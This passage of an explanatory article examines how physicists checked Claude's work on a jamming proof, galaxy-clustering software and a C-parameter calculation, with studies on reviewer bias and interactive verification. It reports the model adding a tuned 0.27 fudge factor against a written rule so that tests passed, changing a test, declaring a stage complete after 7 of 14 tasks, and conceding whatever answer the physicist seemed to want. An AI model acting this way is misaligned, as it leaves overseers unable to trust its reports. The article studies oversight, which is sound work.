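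In *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, Parisi and Zamponi (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.7 found a proof with little supervision, in a conversation of 40 prompts. They first had the model reproduce the old numerical results and asked for a proof only at the end.

The proof uses two functions from the 2014 theory: f, which goes from 1 to 0, and p, which is always positive. Multiplying the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrating makes most of the terms cancel. What remains is

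c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

where c is a third number from the theory, and the capital letters stand for integrals over the whole line:

- K = ∫ p f(1 − f) dt
- N = ∫ p f²(1 − f) dt
- D = ∫ p (f′)² dt

The 2014 paper had shown that D = 2N, so the left side is zero. If K is not zero, a + b must equal 1.

Numerically, f stays between 0 and 1, which makes K positive. Proving this is harder because the equation for f also has solutions that go below zero. The proof therefore returns to the fuller theory to show which solution is physical.

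Parisi and Zamponi had been looking for a deep connection between the functions and had never tried this simple approach. In Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*, Zamponi said he read the model's file on an airplane and immediately saw that the core idea was correct. But the physicists found inconsistencies in the details of an early version, which the model corrected, and they cut passages that were obscure and unnecessary. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* describes these as minor mathematical errors that took several rounds to fix. Neither the paper nor the articles list the errors, but the physicists published the whole conversation.

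The physicists knew what to prove because they knew that a + b = 1, but they still had to read the steps to judge the proof. The paper doesn't report a numerical test, which could also have helped. The identity holds for other values of c, where its two sides are generally not zero, so a program could compare them there. Agreement at the true value of c would reveal little because both sides are zero.

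The proof assumes parts of the 2014 theory, including its equations, D = 2N and the existence of a solution. The two physicists checking the proof helped develop that theory, so they might miss a mistake in it. A separate theory by Matthieu Wyart and colleagues predicts the same relation between the physical quantities, which makes such a mistake less likely.

### Right numbers from a wrong formula

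*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the third project, in which a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo supervised Claude over 12 working days and 57 sessions. Claude wrote about 2,100 lines of software that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program, CLASS-PT, supplied reference results. The project included a log of what went wrong.

According to the main text, the model resolved ten of the log's 15 events by itself, mostly by comparing its numbers with the reference. The physicist sped up two more by noticing that a result had the wrong magnitude, and three required his judgment. But the detailed table includes the introduction of a bogus correction and a change to a test among the events the model handled alone, which leaves nine ordinary bugs that it fixed without help. The labels also rest partly on the physicist's memory.

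The longest delay came from a wrong assumption about physics. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the spacing of galaxies, and later motions of matter blurred it. In maps that use redshift to measure distance, the blurring depends on the angle to the line of sight, but the model's design assumed it was the same in every direction. For 33 sessions the model adjusted coefficients within this design, and each change that improved one result made another worse. The errors ranged from 8% to 86%.

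Nguyen asked the model to reconsider whether its design could represent the physics at all, but it defended the design and kept making adjustments. When he told it that the blurring depends on direction, it rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%. The model had found the relevant part of CLASS-PT in its first sessions but hadn't connected it with the failing tests.

Two of the nine results were still slightly off. The model inserted an extra factor into a formula, searched for the value between 0 and 1 that worked best, and settled on 0.27. All nine results then passed, but the factor broke a written rule against fudge factors. Nguyen asked what the number corresponded to in the theory, or whether it came from CLASS-PT, and it came from neither. Elsewhere, the paper says a different test caught the problem. Setting the factor to zero made the errors exceed 1%,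 which suggested that the factor was compensating for something else. The correct fix was to use the direction-dependent blurring in one more place, which took three lines of code and needed no tuned number.

The physicist, who had chosen a hands-off approach, was also slow to act. He estimates that a rule to call in a person after five to ten sessions without progress would have ended the impasse around session 30 instead of session 56.

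### Which checks need an expert

The physicists relied on a sense of what the answer should look like, questions about a particular step, and comparison with earlier results. Some of this requires no specialist knowledge. The table gives examples from the Schwartz and Nguyen projects.

| Problem | What exposed it | Could a non-expert do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model finished 7 of 14 tasks and declared the stage complete | Counting the tasks | Yes |
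| Formulas in the draft differed from the model's notes | Having the model compare them one by one | Yes |
| Factor of 0.27 with no physical meaning | Asking where it came from, or setting it to zero | Could ask, but might not be able to judge the answer |
| Bugs in the equations for the C-parameter | Standard tests in the field | Only with a list of the tests |
| Blurring assumed equal in all directions | Knowing the physics of redshift maps | No |
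| Factorization formula copied from another system | Hours of checking by a specialist | No |

General questions worked badly in both projects. A model answered no to "Are there more mistakes?" while serious mistakes remained, and the request to reconsider the design changed nothing. The questions that worked were about a specific term, number or physical effect. A non-expert can still ask where every number comes from, and the model in the cosmology project answered that correctly once asked.

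A non-expert can't count on an honest answer, though. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify its formulas, it produced documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper. If he kept pressing, it would eventually give whatever answer he seemed to want. Someone who doesn't know the physics can't easily tell such a concession from a real correction.

### Research that makes people more confident in a wrong answer

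Reviewers also have biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then questioned an OpenAI model and answered again. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, but the model alone scored 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it helped on questions where the model was wrong. That benefit comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

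In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. For each, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Afterward, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw one.

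Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. That seems plausible, but online sources may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Nobody researched the same questions after seeing the opposite answer, a comparison that would have distinguished the two explanations.

The participants were not experts, and none of the questions involved physics. But long derivations offer many chances to make this mistake, because most of their steps are correct and a reader who has verified twenty may check the next one less carefully. One precaution is to write down the expected result, or work out a simple case, before reading the model's answer.

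### When passing a check counts as evidence

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes mathematically how many questions a model should have to answer before a person accepts its claim. The person repeatedly picks a check and the model supplies the details. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out first.

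A check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever the model replies. Choosing checks at random can provide this limit. Together with a limit on how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out a check, it limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim, even if the model adapts its replies to the questions. Requests for clarification don't count as evidence.

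These conditions are demanding for a derivation with a single false step. Suppose it has 30 steps and a person checks one at random each time, without making mistakes. The person would need 89 checks to bring the chance of missing the error below 5%, almost three times the 30 needed to check every step once. If each check instead had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a sound derivation would pass all 89 checks only about 17% of the time.

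Random checks work much better when a false claim fails many of them. To test a claimed product of two matrices, one can apply both sides to a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most about 3% of the time. Substituting random numbers into an equation works similarly, because a false identity fails for most numbers. No comparable random test exists for choosing the right factorization formula or deciding whether the blurring depends on direction.

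This guarantee therefore doesn't cover the physicists' questions. Asking about the 0.27 exposed the problem far faster than random checking would have, but nobody knows how often such a question would miss a similar error. Schwartz recommends asking a model to look again until it finds nothing new, but the miss rate of that method is also unknown.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a series of small checks can be reliable enough when a single reading that takes the same total effort is not, as long as each check is much easier. They tried this only with one AI model questioning another. Whether the accepted answers were more accurate than the rest depended on the task and the models used.

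### How long checking takes

Of the three projects, only the C-parameter calculation has approximate times for both writing and checking. The model's first pass through the seven stages of its plan took about 2.5 hours, and the first full draft was ready by the third day. Getting the results right took about another week of supervised work, and the whole project lasted two weeks. The error in the factorization formula took hours to diagnose, although the request to fix it was two sentences long.

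Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, so even with the checking he finished roughly six to eleven times faster. But he is estimating the time for work he never did, on a problem chosen because he knew how to solve it. Checking could take far longer when the supervisor doesn't know the method. The cosmology log shows that the 0.27 was removed after only 50 minutes, but it doesn't record the physicist's total hours. Zamponi's flight is the only indication of how long the jamming proof took to read.

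### Errors that nobody found

All three accounts come from participants in projects that succeeded, and physicists have less reason to write up a failure. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the account of the C-parameter project. Its author is also optimistic about language models. He told a physics conference in March 2026 that they would surpass human intelligence in five years, according to *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026). His long list of the model's failures is easier to trust than his estimate of the time saved, because the list runs against both his optimism and Anthropic's interest.

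A second reader would make it possible to estimate how many errors the physicists missed. Suppose one specialist finds 20 errors in a draft and another, working separately, finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second specialist found half of the errors that the first found. If the second also found half of all the errors in the draft, the draft contains about 30. Together they found 25, so about 5 remain.

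None of the three projects reports such a comparison. Matching the lists would take judgment, because even trained physicists often disagree about which step is the first false one. The estimate would also be too low if both specialists tended to miss the same errors, such as the one reviewers missed in Hsu's paper.
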